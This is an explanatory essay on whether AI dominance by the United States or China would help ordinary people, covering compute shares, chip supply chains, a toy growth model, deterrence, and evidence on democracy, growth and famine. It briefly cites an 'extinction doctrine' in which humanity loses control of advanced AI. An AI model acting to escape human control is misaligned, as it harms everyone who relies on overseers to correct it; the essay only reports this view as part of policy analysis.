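# Would AI dominance by one state be better or worse for ordinary people?

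## What would AI dominance by one state mean, and could it happen?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work, such as writing, programming, translating and planning. Companies build the most capable systems, called frontier models, by training them on vast amounts of data in large data centres full of specialised chips. The chips and data centres are together called compute, and few countries have much of it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research institute that tracks the industry, places the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. Politicians, company heads and academics now argue over what would happen if one of the two got so far ahead that the rest of the world had to accept its terms.

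AI dominance here means a lead in AI large enough for one state to set terms that others cannot refuse or escape. The leading state is the one that has, or is assumed to have, such a lead. How much a lead is worth depends on what AI can do, and most writers on the subject have two thresholds in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

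AI dominance by one state could affect ordinary people's income, safety, freedom and political voice, meaning some say over the decisions that bind them. It could improve some of these without improving others. For example, a leading state might supply the whole world with cheap medicines but leave most of the world without any say in how it used its power. The effects may also differ between insiders, the ordinary people who live under the leading state's government, and outsiders, who do not. Americans make up about 4 per cent of humanity and Chinese citizens about 17 per cent, so if either state led, more than four in five people would live outside it.

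Whether dominance by one state would be better or worse also depends on the alternative. American dominance could be compared with Chinese dominance, with a world of several AI powers in which none can overrule the others, or with broad access, where most people can use AI close to the frontier and to some degree own or alter it. Showing that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance does not establish whether either would be better than having no dominant state.

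### Degrees of dominance

People use "AI dominance" for very different situations. The mildest is a commercial and technical lead, in which one state's companies build the best models, own most of the compute and collect most of the revenue, while other countries pay high prices or use slightly older models. Many earlier technologies followed this pattern. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that with electricity, cars and computers, a few inventors and founders got rich, but every developed country ended up with the technology and the balance of power between states hardly changed. Such a lead falls short of full AI dominance because other states can still refuse the leader's terms and withstand the consequences.

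Dependence gives a state a stronger hold over other countries. If a country's hospitals, banks, tax office and army all come to run on models in American data centres, or on chips that only America's allies can make, Washington can threaten to cut them off. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, borrows from political science the idea that a state with jurisdiction over the hub of a network can deny others access to it or watch what passes through. Akimitsu points out that a critical input usually makes up a small part of the cost of the finished product, so a rise in its price adds little to that cost, while losing the input stops production. A country's dependence should therefore be judged by how long it could go without the input. Some countries could hold out and others could not, so a state may hold AI dominance over dozens of smaller countries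 but not over its chief rival.

The most extreme form of AI dominance is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could overpower all others. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an analysis by the research organisation Forethought, takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 wrote of advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Such a state could make itself what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single highest decision-maker that nobody can challenge. The obvious route is military, but Forethought examines another, in which the leading state's economy outgrows everyone else's without the state attacking anybody or breaching any international norm.

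### How a small lead could grow

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' published views on advanced AI into three groups. The "extinction doctrine" is that humanity will lose control of it. The "replacement doctrine" is that it will take over much human work but leave the order among states more or less intact. The "dominance doctrine" is that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The paper describes this last view without endorsing it.

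According to the doctrine, AI systems will learn to do most of the work of AI research. Progress will then no longer be limited by the pace of human experts, and whoever reaches this point first, even by a little, will improve faster than anyone behind. Shortages of chips and energy may slow the leader, but its AI will also help design better chips. The leader will next use its AI to develop weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, swarms of drones, and defences against nuclear missiles. Eventually it will be able to neutralise its opponents while losing little itself, and it will use that power, or the threat of it, to shut down every other AI programme. All this assumes that the leader keeps control of its own AI, which believers in the extinction doctrine deny.

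*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on very fast AI progress, gives reasons for taking the early steps seriously. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year. When the paper came out, the computation used in notable frontier training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. The AI company Anthropic informally estimated that refinements after training added another factor of three. Together, these multiply to more than thirtyfold a year. If AI could do the work of human researchers, total research effort would begin to grow at closer to that pace.

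To get from ideas to industry, the paper calculates how fast a stock of humanoid robots could grow. If a robot costs $100,000, earns its owner $250,000 a year and costs $25,000 a year to run, it pays for itself in under six months. An owner who reinvested everything could therefore double the stock about twice a year. This result depends mostly on the $250,000 figure, which assumes that a robot earns five times the pay of the worker it replaces.

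None of this yet explains why a lead should widen when the follower travels the same road. A toy model in one of the paper's footnotes does. Let country B's economy at time t have the size e^(t^n), where e is about 2.718, and let country A's have the size e^((t+c)^n). Both follow the same curve, and A is further along it by c units of time. Divide A's economy by B's and the ratio is

R(t) = e^((t+c)^n − t^n)

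With n = 1, which is ordinary exponential growth, the exponent reduces to c, so the ratio never changes. With n = 2 and c = 1, the exponent is (t+1)² − t², or 2t + 1, which keeps rising as t increases.

| Time t | A's size relative to B's, n = 1, c = 1 | A's size relative to B's, n = 2, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | about 20 |
| 2 | 2.7 | about 150 |

The difference comes from the growth rates. When n = 1, both economies grow at the same constant rate. When n = 2, B's growth rate is 2t and A's is 2(t+1), so both rates keep rising, but A always grows faster even though its only advantage is that it started earlier.

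B never falls further behind in time, though. It reaches A's present size exactly one unit later, whether t = 1 or t = 100. The gap in size widens because each unit of time brings more growth than the last. The gap also depends on c. With c = 1, A already has a substantial lead at the start, when it is 2.7 times as large as B. With c = 0.1, A starts 1 per cent ahead, and is 23 per cent ahead at t = 1 and 51 per cent ahead at t = 2. The gap still grows without limit, but a rival would have much longer to respond.

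The two countries in this model neither trade nor learn from each other, but Forethought also considers what happens when countries do both. Once countries trade, the largest trading bloc grows fastest, rather than the largest country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A state would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought thinks that AI might raise the American share above half, and cites Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold in the industrial revolution. The American share is too large to rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would take the share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

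A state that stopped trading would also lose goods it cannot make, such as advanced chips, which no country can produce alone. Forethought replies that if output were doubling every year or faster, a government might accept a sharp but short loss for the sake of lasting supremacy. The objection it finds hardest to answer is that other states could imitate the leader. Copying is faster than discovery, which is how Japan and later China grew so much faster than the United States for decades.

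### The standings at the end of 2026

The American lead is widest in compute. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of all AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself, a ratio of roughly seven to one. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, puts the ratio at about sixteen to one. The difference between the two figures shows how rough such counts are, but both put the United States well ahead. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly survey of AI, also finds the United States ahead, with 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country.

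China cannot soon make up the difference with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because each Huawei chip is much weaker, Huawei's output would provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Even with deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production, the Council on Foreign Relations put the figure at 4 per cent for 2026 and 2 per cent for 2027. American export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Chinese factories make too little high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

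This lead belongs more to companies than to the US government. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. These companies want to sell abroad, and the US government can use their compute to gain power over other states only to the extent that it can direct the companies.

The gap in models is far narrower. 80,000 Hours reports that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese systems score about as well as American systems did six and a half months earlier. Most Chinese developers release their best work as open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model. Users in any country can therefore download models that are roughly half a year behind the American frontier.

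Other measures give different impressions. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), by ChinaTechNews staff, cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous twelve months. In October, the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent. But at the end of November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the answers of another.

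A shrinking percentage gap between US and Chinese models on a test may reflect the test as much as the models, because two models that both score near the top will differ by only a few points, however far apart they are on harder work. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, while commentators kept saying that China was catching up. The lag in months seems a better guide, and most estimates range from six to nine months.

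Nobody owns the whole compute supply chain. Akimitsu measured the concentration of each link with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. A market with four equal sellers scores 2,500, and one with a single seller scores 10,000. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

| Link in the chain | Akimitsu's index | Who supplies it |
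|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | a dozen providers |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | several large platforms |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | three firms |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | one firm, for close to 90 per cent |
| Gallium | close to 9,800 | one country, for almost all |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | one firm |

The tightest bottlenecks are outside the United States. The lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, come from the Dutch company ASML. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, and the gallium comes from China. An American government that wanted to dictate terms to the world would need Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation, and a Chinese government would need to manage without it. The two rivals can hurt each other, but Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in chip supplies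 as the United States. Some of these bottlenecks may not last. Wherever Akimitsu could compare mineral reserves with refining, the reserves were spread more widely, so the bottleneck comes from past investment in refineries, and other countries could invest too.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

The dominance doctrine depends entirely on its first step, and the evidence on that step is hard to interpret. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. Amadori and colleagues cite METR's earlier finding that this length doubled every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March, METR lowered its values for recent models by up to a fifth, but progress has quickened even with that correction.

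If China's lag of six and a half months also applies to METR's measure, then at a doubling time of seven months, China's models can handle tasks about half as long as the leader's can. At a doubling time of 89 days, they can handle tasks only about a fifth as long. The same lag in months leaves China further behind when the doubling time is shorter, which is how a lead behaves in the toy model when n is greater than 1. A steady lag of half a year is therefore not reassuring by itself.

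Faster progress could have causes other than AI doing the research, such as growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a doubling time of nine months for new computing capacity, or growth of about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. This is exponential growth, the n = 1 case, with no sign so far that the growth rate itself is rising. To show that AI is speeding up its own development, one would have to find research moving faster than the extra chips and staff can explain, and a chart of task lengths cannot separate AI's contribution from theirs. The toy model also describes whole economies, and Forethought admits that most economists do not expect even AGI to accelerate growth by much.

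Compute may also limit how far the loop can run, and *Astral Codex Ten* doubts a sudden leap to superintelligence for this reason. An AI might design a better chip in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build the factory to make it. Chip industry schedules give this doubt some support, since Huawei's plan for stacking its circuits in layers runs to 2030 and Nvidia's equivalent is due in 2028.

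### Leaks, followers and the bomb

China lags the United States by about half a year, which is surprisingly short given that it has a fraction of the compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, a rule of thumb that rests mostly on private conversations. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind, which is within that range, if it could not follow the United States so closely. If both are roughly right, following closely lets China close about half of the gap that would otherwise exist.

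American AI technology reaches China by many routes. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They train on the answers of American models, adopt savings that American laboratories have already proved, and buy the same training material later and cheaper. Knowledge also spreads through espionage, blog posts and conversations between researchers at parties. Chips are smuggled in too. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, making up about a third of the country's total compute. This excludes the computing power that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres, which American rules generally allowed at the time of the estimate.

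Some leaks would stop once AI did the research. Secrets spread largely through people who change jobs, gossip or take bribes, and a laboratory that ran on AI would need few people who knew anything worth stealing. A government could also end distillation by forbidding the sale of access to its best models. Forethought doubts that the technology would be contained by default. Rival American companies would compete for foreign customers, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. German engineers would end up using American AI to learn how to build new machines in German plants, and Germany would then have the machines. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely version is a bloc of the United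 States and its allies that extends today's chip controls against authoritarian states.

Current policy is inconsistent even on those controls. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Nvidia was preparing to export its H200 chip to China, which the Council on Foreign Relations thinks could significantly erode the American advantage. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites an estimate that a looser export policy on advanced chips would shrink the American advantage in new compute from 10–30x to about 2x.

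China, which is behind, also has a plan. According to Astral Codex Ten, it accepts that its models will lag for about ten years while it builds up a chip industry. In the meantime, it tries to win on applications by using slightly weaker AI in factories, drones and missile systems, while the United States uses its better AI to answer questions from data centres. Gul (2026) adds in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the United States has three frontier companies and China has a changing group of dozens, so the failure of any one Chinese company would have little effect on the race. The plan makes sense if AI improves gradually. If one side reached superintelligence a year before the other, a large stock of drones might be of little use to the side that was behind.

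Whether a lead in AI would give one state dominance depends on how much worse it is to be second. Dan Wang, who writes on Chinese technology, thinks that being second is usually nearly as good as being first. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes his argument that Chinese laboratories would follow closely if American ones built superintelligence, and that the United States would no more keep a monopoly on it than it did on the atomic bomb. The Lowy Institute's Sam Roggeveen replies that it may have mattered little who came second in the Cold War, but the Second World War would have gone differently had Germany or Japan built the bomb first. A short monopoly is enough if its holder is willing to use it at once. Astral Codex Ten argues that a country either has the bomb or does not, whereas a country two years behind in AI has a somewhat worse AI, unless sudden,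 runaway self-improvement makes AI all-or-nothing too.

Nuclear weapons are also a more direct obstacle. A state that can still destroy an attacker's cities after a first strike can refuse nearly any demand, however outdated its AI. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect AI to remove this protection. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay *Situational Awareness* did much to spread the doctrine, on how better sensors and robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile could do this. Others count on cyberattacks against the rival's means of retaliation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also takes seriously the possibility of effective missile defence, and notes that a rival who saw it coming might strike first.

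Amadori and colleagues report such claims but do not test them, and a defence would have to meet a very high standard. A shield that stopped 99% of 500 warheads would still let five through, and it would have to work that well the first time it faced a real attack. No leader could be sure of this in advance, and deterrence depends on that doubt. However, nuclear weapons protect a state from conquest but do not supply it with chips, and most states have no nuclear weapons.

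On the evidence of 2026, the United States has a commercial and technical lead, and dependence looks likely for much of the world. Countries other than the United States and China share the remaining 18 per cent or so of AI compute. Any of them can download a Chinese model half a year behind the frontier, but none can run it at scale without hardware from a handful of foreign suppliers. China is in a stronger position because it has its own models, its own chips, though weaker ones, a hold on the gallium supply and a nuclear arsenal. A decisive strategic advantage over China remains conjecture. It would require AI research that speeds itself up by more than its extra chips explain, a government able to stop most leaks, and a way round nuclear retaliation. Nobody has yet shown any of these. Such an advantage would become more plausible if China fell more months behind and each month of progress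 also came to matter more.

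## Do democracies govern ordinary people better?

The usual argument for preferring American dominance to Chinese is that the United States is a democracy. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, each made that argument at length in a 2024 essay.

### The case for a democratic lead

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its plan to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining autocracies would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the contest and taking the benefits. Amodei hoped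 for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

The offer could be worth a great deal. In Amodei's "dream scenario", poor countries grow by 20 per cent a year, which he thought would take sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 a head to China's present income in five to ten years. It would take about ten, because $2,000 growing at that rate becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, and China's income is around $13,000 a head. He was more confident about medicine, and guessed that perhaps half of AI's health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. In rich countries he expected most people to get access, partly because political institutions there respond better to citizens.

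Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy by itself, and he worried that better surveillance and propaganda would help autocrats, so he thought it mattered who led in AI. He argued that if democracies had the best AI, they could counter autocratic propaganda and give people under autocracies information and AI services that their rulers could not block.

Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) is more about war. In 1991 an American-led coalition, which barely matched Iraq in numbers but was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, won a ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. A dictator with such a lead could conquer other countries and rule his own through robot soldiers and police that would never rebel.

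Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a system that can experiment and correct its errors. He also wants the United States to have a long lead for safety reasons. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that its AI was under control, but a country only two months ahead would fall behind if it did the same. In his account, the United States would offer its rivals a settlement once it was clearly winning.

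Amodei has since added conditions. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he compared democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He called for a ban on using AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he described a coalition whose members would share chips, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. States that were not natural allies could join if they met its standards. Entry would therefore depend partly on how a government used AI, not only on whether it held elections.

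Amodei still thinks democracies should lead in AI. After the 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic complained that the need for democracies to keep the lead had received too little attention. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that a lead of 12 to 24 months was within reach, and that the political system in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted companies to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could catch up. But he insisted that no slowdown should let China overtake, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) notes that he admitted the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down, which was also Aschenbrenner's point about safety.

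Aschenbrenner founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University, which sets his essay as course reading. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes him as saying in an interview that what is at stake is "whether liberal democracy survives". Both men stand to profit from the build-up they recommend, which is a reason to check their argument carefully but does not make it wrong.

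The argument has three premises:

- Democracies treat ordinary people better than autocracies do.
- They would still do so if they had advanced AI.
- Whoever leads in AI decides whose institutions spread.

Some critics reject the whole strategy on other grounds. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. His main worry is that nobody yet knows how to control AGI, so a race to build it could end badly for the winner too. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that a country's autocratic rule at home does not show that it threatens anyone else. By the same reasoning, a democracy's good record at home does not show that it will treat foreigners well.

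History gives some support to the premise that a dominant state's institutions spread. In *Aftershocks* (2017), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky examined what followed sudden changes in the ranking of great powers during the twentieth century. Democracy spread after the First World War and again after the Soviet collapse. Fascism gained imitators in the 1930s, when Germany was recovering and the democracies were in a slump, and after 1945 both American and Soviet institutions spread. Other states copied the winner, took its money or gave in to its armies. This is only a handful of cases, however, and many of the new democracies of 1919 and the 1990s did not last. For Amodei's "eternal 1991" to happen, AI would have to make the next wave of democracy more durable.

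### Why a ruler would serve the public

It is not obvious why voting should make governments treat people better, since voters can be ill-informed and politicians can lie. The best-known general explanation is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that all rulers want to stay in power but differ in the size of their winning coalition, the group whose support they must keep to do so. This group may be a few hundred generals, officials and businessmen in a military dictatorship, while in a democracy it is roughly half of the voters.

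A ruler can offer this coalition private rewards, such as cash, contracts and permission to steal, which go only to its members. The ruler can also provide public goods, such as clean water, courts and peace, which benefit everybody, including people whose support the ruler does not need. Private rewards have to be divided, so each member's share shrinks as the coalition grows, but clean water is worth as much to each person however many others drink it.

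Suppose a country of 1,000,000 people has a revenue of 1,000,000 units. The ruler can give it all to the coalition or spend it all on clinics and clean water worth 5 units to each inhabitant.

| Size of winning coalition | Private reward for each member | Value of public goods to each member | What members prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 5 | private rewards |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5 | private rewards |
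| 200,000 | 5 | 5 | no preference |
| 500,000 | 2 | 5 | public goods |

The public goods are worth 5,000,000 units to the country, five times what they cost. A ruler who depends on 100 people will not provide them, because each supporter would lose 9,995 units. A ruler who depends on 500,000 people will provide them, even if that ruler is no kinder. In general, if revenue is R, the coalition has W members and the public goods are worth v to each person, members prefer public goods when R/W is less than v, or W is greater than R/v. Here, that means the coalition must have more than 200,000 members.

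The theory also explains why bad rulers with small coalitions can last so long. It is named after the selectorate, which is everyone who could in principle belong to a winning coalition. Suppose this is all 1,000,000 inhabitants. A supporter who deserts the ruler for a challenger may not get a place in the new coalition. If places go at random, the chance of getting one is W divided by the size of the selectorate, which is one in two for a coalition of 500,000 and one in 10,000 for a coalition of 100. A member of the smaller coalition would be giving up 10,000 units for a tiny chance of getting them back, and so will put up with a great deal before deserting.

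Real governments mix both kinds of spending, and nobody can count a winning coalition directly. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues estimated its size from features of political systems, such as how openly a country chooses its leader, which are also part of what people mean by democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone, in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), reanalysed the data and found that much of the apparent effect of coalition size disappeared once they controlled properly for democracy. The original team replied with new tests that supported the theory. The dispute matters because AI could reduce the number of people a ruler needs while elections, courts and newspapers continue. If good government depends on coalition size alone, such a country would soon be worse governed, but if it also depends on these other institutions, they might delay the decline for a time.

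### Growth, famine and infant deaths

Democracies are on average much richer than autocracies, but this is weak evidence that democracy makes countries richer, because wealth may help democracy survive. Comparing a country's economy before and after it became democratic can also mislead, because dictatorships often fall during economic crises and the new democracy then starts from a slump.

Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu and colleagues tackled both problems in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019). They followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes back. They compared each country with its own past and adjusted for its income over the previous four years, so in effect they compared new democracies with autocracies that had been through a similar slump. About 25 years after a country became democratic, its income per head was roughly 20 per cent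 higher than it would otherwise have been. That is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is useful but would be hard for people to notice at the time.

Acemoglu and colleagues ran a further test based on the tendency of democracy to arrive in regional waves, as it did in Latin America and eastern Europe. Neighbours' revolutions can push a country towards democracy whatever the state of its own economy. They again found a gain, this time somewhat larger. The result would be misleading if something else that swept through the region, such as a revival of trade, had raised growth directly. Earlier research was much less favourable to democracy. In 2008, Hristos Doucouliagos and Mehmet Ulubaşoğlu pooled 483 estimates from 84 studies and found no direct effect of democracy on growth, although they did find indirect benefits through education and stability. Acemoglu and colleagues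 dealt with slumps better than most of those studies did, but the size of the gain remains uncertain.

Official growth figures probably make autocracies look better than they are. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared reported growth in 184 countries with satellite readings of their lights at night, which governments cannot easily fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more economic growth than democracies. He estimated that they overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so a reported 8 per cent would be about 6. If so, studies that rely on official figures may underestimate how much democracy adds to growth.

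Income per head is an average, though, and a rise of a fifth need not reach the poor. Evidence on survival is more direct. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. Famines seldom kill more than a small part of the population, and a government can usually prevent them at modest cost by giving destitute people paid work so they can buy food. Rulers who face elections and a free press have a strong reason to do so. India had famines until the end of British rule, including one in Bengal in 1943 that killed two to three million people, and has had none on that scale since.

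China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed about 30 million people, by the estimate Sen uses. Part of the cause was that local officials, afraid to report failure, exaggerated their harvests so much that the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. A free press would have told the rulers, as well as the public, about the shortage, which is the error correction Aschenbrenner has in mind.

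Olivier Rubin's *Democracy and Famine* (2011) challenges Sen's claim by pointing to hunger crises under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Whether these cases contradict Sen depends on what counts as a famine and as a functioning democracy. Sen's own work shows a more serious limitation. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that India had about 3.9 million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's ordinary death rate. Every eight years, these extra deaths equalled the toll of the Chinese famine. Elections seem to be good at preventing disasters that make headlines but much less good at ending chronic hunger, which gets little news coverage.

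Studies of infant mortality disagree in a similar way. Michael Ross found in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006) that democracies spend more on health and education, but that the extra money seems to go mostly to middle- and high-income people. Earlier studies had left out many autocracies with good health records because their data were missing. After Ross filled in the missing data and allowed for lasting differences between countries, he found that democracy had little or no effect on deaths among infants and young children.

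Masayuki Kudamatsu's *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2012) compared babies born to the same mother before and after her country became democratic, using surveys from 28 countries in which women had listed all their births. Because the comparison was within families, a change in which women were having children could not explain the results. Infant mortality fell by 12 deaths per 1,000 births, about an eighth of the average rate. The fall seemed to come from better health services rather than higher incomes.

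Kudamatsu studied African countries after the Cold War, where a new government could save many lives with simple measures. His comparison is more convincing than Ross's for those countries, but Ross covered most of the world over three decades. Democracy probably helps poor people where cheap, visible improvements are available, but not reliably everywhere.

### China's escape from poverty

The largest reduction in poverty in history took place under an autocracy. According to *Four Decades of Poverty Reduction in China* (2022), by the World Bank and a Chinese government research centre, close to 800 million people in China rose above $1.90 a day over 40 years, accounting for almost three-quarters of the worldwide fall in extreme poverty. India, a democracy for nearly all of that time, began with a smaller share of its people in extreme poverty and reduced it much more slowly.

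False statistics cannot explain away China's growth. If reported growth of 9 per cent a year were overstated by 35 per cent, Martínez's average, the true rate would be about 6.7 per cent, and the economy would still have grown thirteenfold over 40 years. That average may not apply to China. Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, who also used night lights, concluded that official Chinese figures for recent years might even be too low.

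A better reply is that the same party had caused much of the earlier poverty. Many of the first gains came after 1978, when it let farming families sell what they grew beyond a fixed quota, in effect undoing the collective farms it had created. Autocracies also vary enormously. North Korea has one-party rule too, and its people have no way to replace their leaders with ones like China's. Democracy's average gain of 20 per cent is small compared with what China achieved, but someone choosing a system without knowing who would run it would also have to consider the chance of a leader like Mao.

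China still poses a problem for selectorate theory, which predicts that a party answering to so few people would enrich those few and neglect everyone else. *Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu, 2008) offers a possible explanation, arguing that autocracies do well when the ruling group can remove a leader who performs badly without losing power itself. China's party had another reason to make its people richer, because its revenue, exports and army all depended on their work.

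### How much of the record carries over to AI

Every government in these studies needed its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army and police, so the studies cannot separate how much of democracy's advantage comes from votes and how much from this dependence. Amodei writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population, and fears that it may stop working if AI removes that need. His premise that democracies would still treat people well with AI is therefore more doubtful than the premise that they have done so until now.

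The growth result seems least likely to carry over. Acemoglu and colleagues found signs that democracy raises income by increasing investment and by spending more on schools and health. A government gets a return on that spending when educated, healthy people produce more, but the return is smaller when machines do most of the producing.

The results on famine and infant deaths may carry over better. Babies produce nothing for many years and starving farm labourers pay hardly any tax, yet elected governments have helped both. Democracies also treat pensioners generously, though they no longer work, because they vote. The pressure to help these groups seems to come from elections and publicity, which AI would not end just by taking over people's jobs.

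The past success of China's government is weaker evidence about a future with AI than the past success of elected governments. China's people could not vote the party out, so their protection came from the party's need for their labour and its fear of unrest, both of which AI could weaken. Anthropic argues that the need for human enforcers has always limited authoritarian rule, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. For insiders, the case for democracy may become stronger, provided that voters can still remove a government that no longer needs their work or obedience.

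## How would a dominant democracy treat people outside its borders?

A democracy's good record at home is weak evidence of how it would treat foreigners, because elections protect the people who can vote in them. If the United States held AI dominance, about 96 per cent of humanity would have no vote in the government whose terms they had to accept. An American president needs the support of some 80 million voters, so has good reason to pay for clean water in Ohio. People in Lagos cannot join that winning coalition, so under selectorate theory the president has no reason to pay for clean water there unless American voters care or gain something themselves, as they do when an epidemic abroad ends before it reaches them.

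Rafizadeh, a political scientist writing in Arab News, expects AI to widen the gaps between countries at first. Later, he thinks, so many people will be left behind that societies will be forced to share. But he has in mind voters, workers and protesters, who can threaten their own government, whereas people in Dhaka, for example, cannot vote out an American president.

### When giving costs almost nothing

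A better reason for hope is that generosity could cost the leading state a very small share of its income. If its economy grew to a hundred times the world's output today, 1 per cent of it would equal all of today's output, or about $14,000 a year for each person alive. That is seven times the income per head that Amodei gives for sub-Saharan Africa.

An economy that grows at a yearly rate g takes ln(100)/ln(1 + g) years to become a hundred times as large. If the leading state were the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output, its economy would have to grow four-hundredfold to produce a hundred times what the whole world produces now.

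| Growth per year | Years to grow 100-fold | Years to grow 400-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 156 | 203 |
| 10% | 48 | 63 |
| 20% | 25 | 33 |
| 100% | 7 | 9 |

Even a stingy dominant state might do a lot of good. The United States now gives about 0.1 per cent of its income in aid. The same share of an economy a hundred times today's world output would be worth about $1,400 a year for each person on Earth, more than the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. Useful amounts would come much sooner. After ten years of growth at 20 per cent, the American economy would be six times its present size, and 1 per cent of it would be about $1.8 trillion a year, ten times what the main donor countries gave in 2025. Some gifts would cost even less, because a drug design or a trained model costs almost nothing to copy.

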